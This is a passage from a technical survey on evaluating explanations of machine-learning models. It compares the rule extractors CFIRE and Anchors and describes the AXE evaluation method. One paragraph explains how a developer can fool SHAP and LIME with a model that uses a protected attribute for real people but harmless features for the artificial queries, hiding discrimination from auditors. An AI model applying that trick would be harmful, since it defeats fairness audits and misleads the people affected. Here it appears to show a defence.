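The researchers counted a set of rules as inadequate if it had no rule for some class or was no more precise than chance. CFIRE produced inadequate rules for 13 of the 700 networks, the limited version of Anchors for 564, and the unlimited version for 65. Unlimited Anchors used about twice as many rules as CFIRE overall and did better on eight of the 14 datasets. The comparison with limited Anchors is somewhat unfair, since the limit came from CFIRE's results and CFIRE builds rules for each class separately.

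A test on one network per dataset could have missed much of this. The limited version of Anchors' scores on the blood donation data had a standard deviation of 0.26, so they depended heavily on which network it explained.

CFIRE's low standard deviations show that its rules describe each network about equally well, but the rules may still differ across the 50 networks. They can differ even for a single network. For one blood donation network, CFIRE with LIME identified donors by how recently and how much they had given, while CFIRE with integrated gradients used only the amount. The two sets of rules had F₁ fidelity scores of 0.899 and 0.895, which give almost no reason to prefer either one.

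These scores measure fidelity, not agreement with the true labels. On the home equity data, the rules had a precision of 0.89 and the networks were 73% accurate. If the networks are also 73% accurate on the records the rules cover, the rules could match the true labels on anywhere from 62% to 84% of those records.

### The case against a single reference answer

Most of the tests in the previous sections compare explanations with one reference answer. Rawal, Fu and colleagues object in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) that a fixed reference rewards the same explanation whatever the model does. An image benchmark might give full marks for highlighting the animal in a picture even if the model used the background. They propose a principle called model relativism, which requires the score to depend on the model being explained.

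Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply the objection to equally accurate models. They consider two linear models that make similar predictions, one with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with 0.5 and 0.3. Even when an explanation is compared with the model's own coefficients, rank correlation and top-k overlap use only the order of the features, which is the same for both models. An explanation that ranks the first feature highest gets a perfect score for either model, although that feature is relatively more important in the model with the 0.7 coefficient.

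Using ranks causes part of this problem. The first feature's share of the total weight is 0.70 in one model and about 0.63 in the other, so a score that compares shares, such as the normalized error used in the simulations, can differ between the two models.

The rest of the objection depends on what the explanation is for. If x₂ in the opening example is a protected attribute, an auditor needs to know whether a bank uses 2x₁ or 2x₂, and a single reference for the whole Rashomon set would hide the difference. A scientist needs that single reference, because the data-generating process is the same for every model in the set.

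### AXE: predicting the model from its important features

Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative, AXE ("ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation"), based on the idea that a good explanation should name features that help someone predict the model's output. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each record, take the n features that its explanation rates as most important.
2. Find the k records in the dataset that are closest to it on those features alone.
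3. Predict the model's output for the record from the model's outputs for these neighbours.
4. Report the share of records for which the prediction is correct.

The analyst can repeat this for different values of n and combine the results, so that the score reflects the full ranking of features. In one illustration, the data form four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive. For a record in the first cluster, an explanation that names x₁ scores about 1, because the record's neighbours all have the same output. If the explanation names x₂ instead, the neighbours fall on both sides of the boundary and the score is about 0.5.

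AXE uses only real records, which protects it from a known way to fool SHAP and LIME. Both methods query the model on artificial records, so a developer can build a model that uses a protected attribute for real people and harmless features for artificial ones. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from data on credit and criminal justice. For all ten, AXE scored the correct explanations, which named the protected attribute, above those that named the harmless features. Two existing scores, which measure how much the output changes when the analyst alters a feature, failed to do so in ten of 20 comparisons.

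A drawback of using only real records is that AXE has trouble telling which of two strongly correlated features a model uses. If a model's output is 1 whenever x₁ is positive, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁, an explanation that names x₂ still predicts the output about 95% of the time. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, AXE can't distinguish an explanation that names x₁ from one that names x₂. Two models with the same outputs on every record get the same scores even if they use different features, so AXE can't fully satisfy model relativism.

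Rawal and colleagues designed AXE for local explanations of tabular data. A local explanation can list different features for each record, which creates a loophole. Suppose a model's outputs are evenly split between two classes and ten features are unrelated to them. For any record and any one of these features, there is about a 50% chance that the record's neighbours on that feature mostly share its output. An explainer that chose such a feature whenever one existed would be right for about 99.9% of records. A global ranking doesn't have this loophole because it lists the same features for every record.

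AXE also doesn't test whether the model is right about the data, because it predicts the model's outputs rather than the recorded outcomes. A model trained on randomly shuffled outcomes could have explanations with perfect AXE scores. An analyst could replace the model's outputs with the recorded outcomes in the third and fourth steps. For a global ranking, the result would estimate how well the top features predict the outcome, but it would no longer depend on the model.
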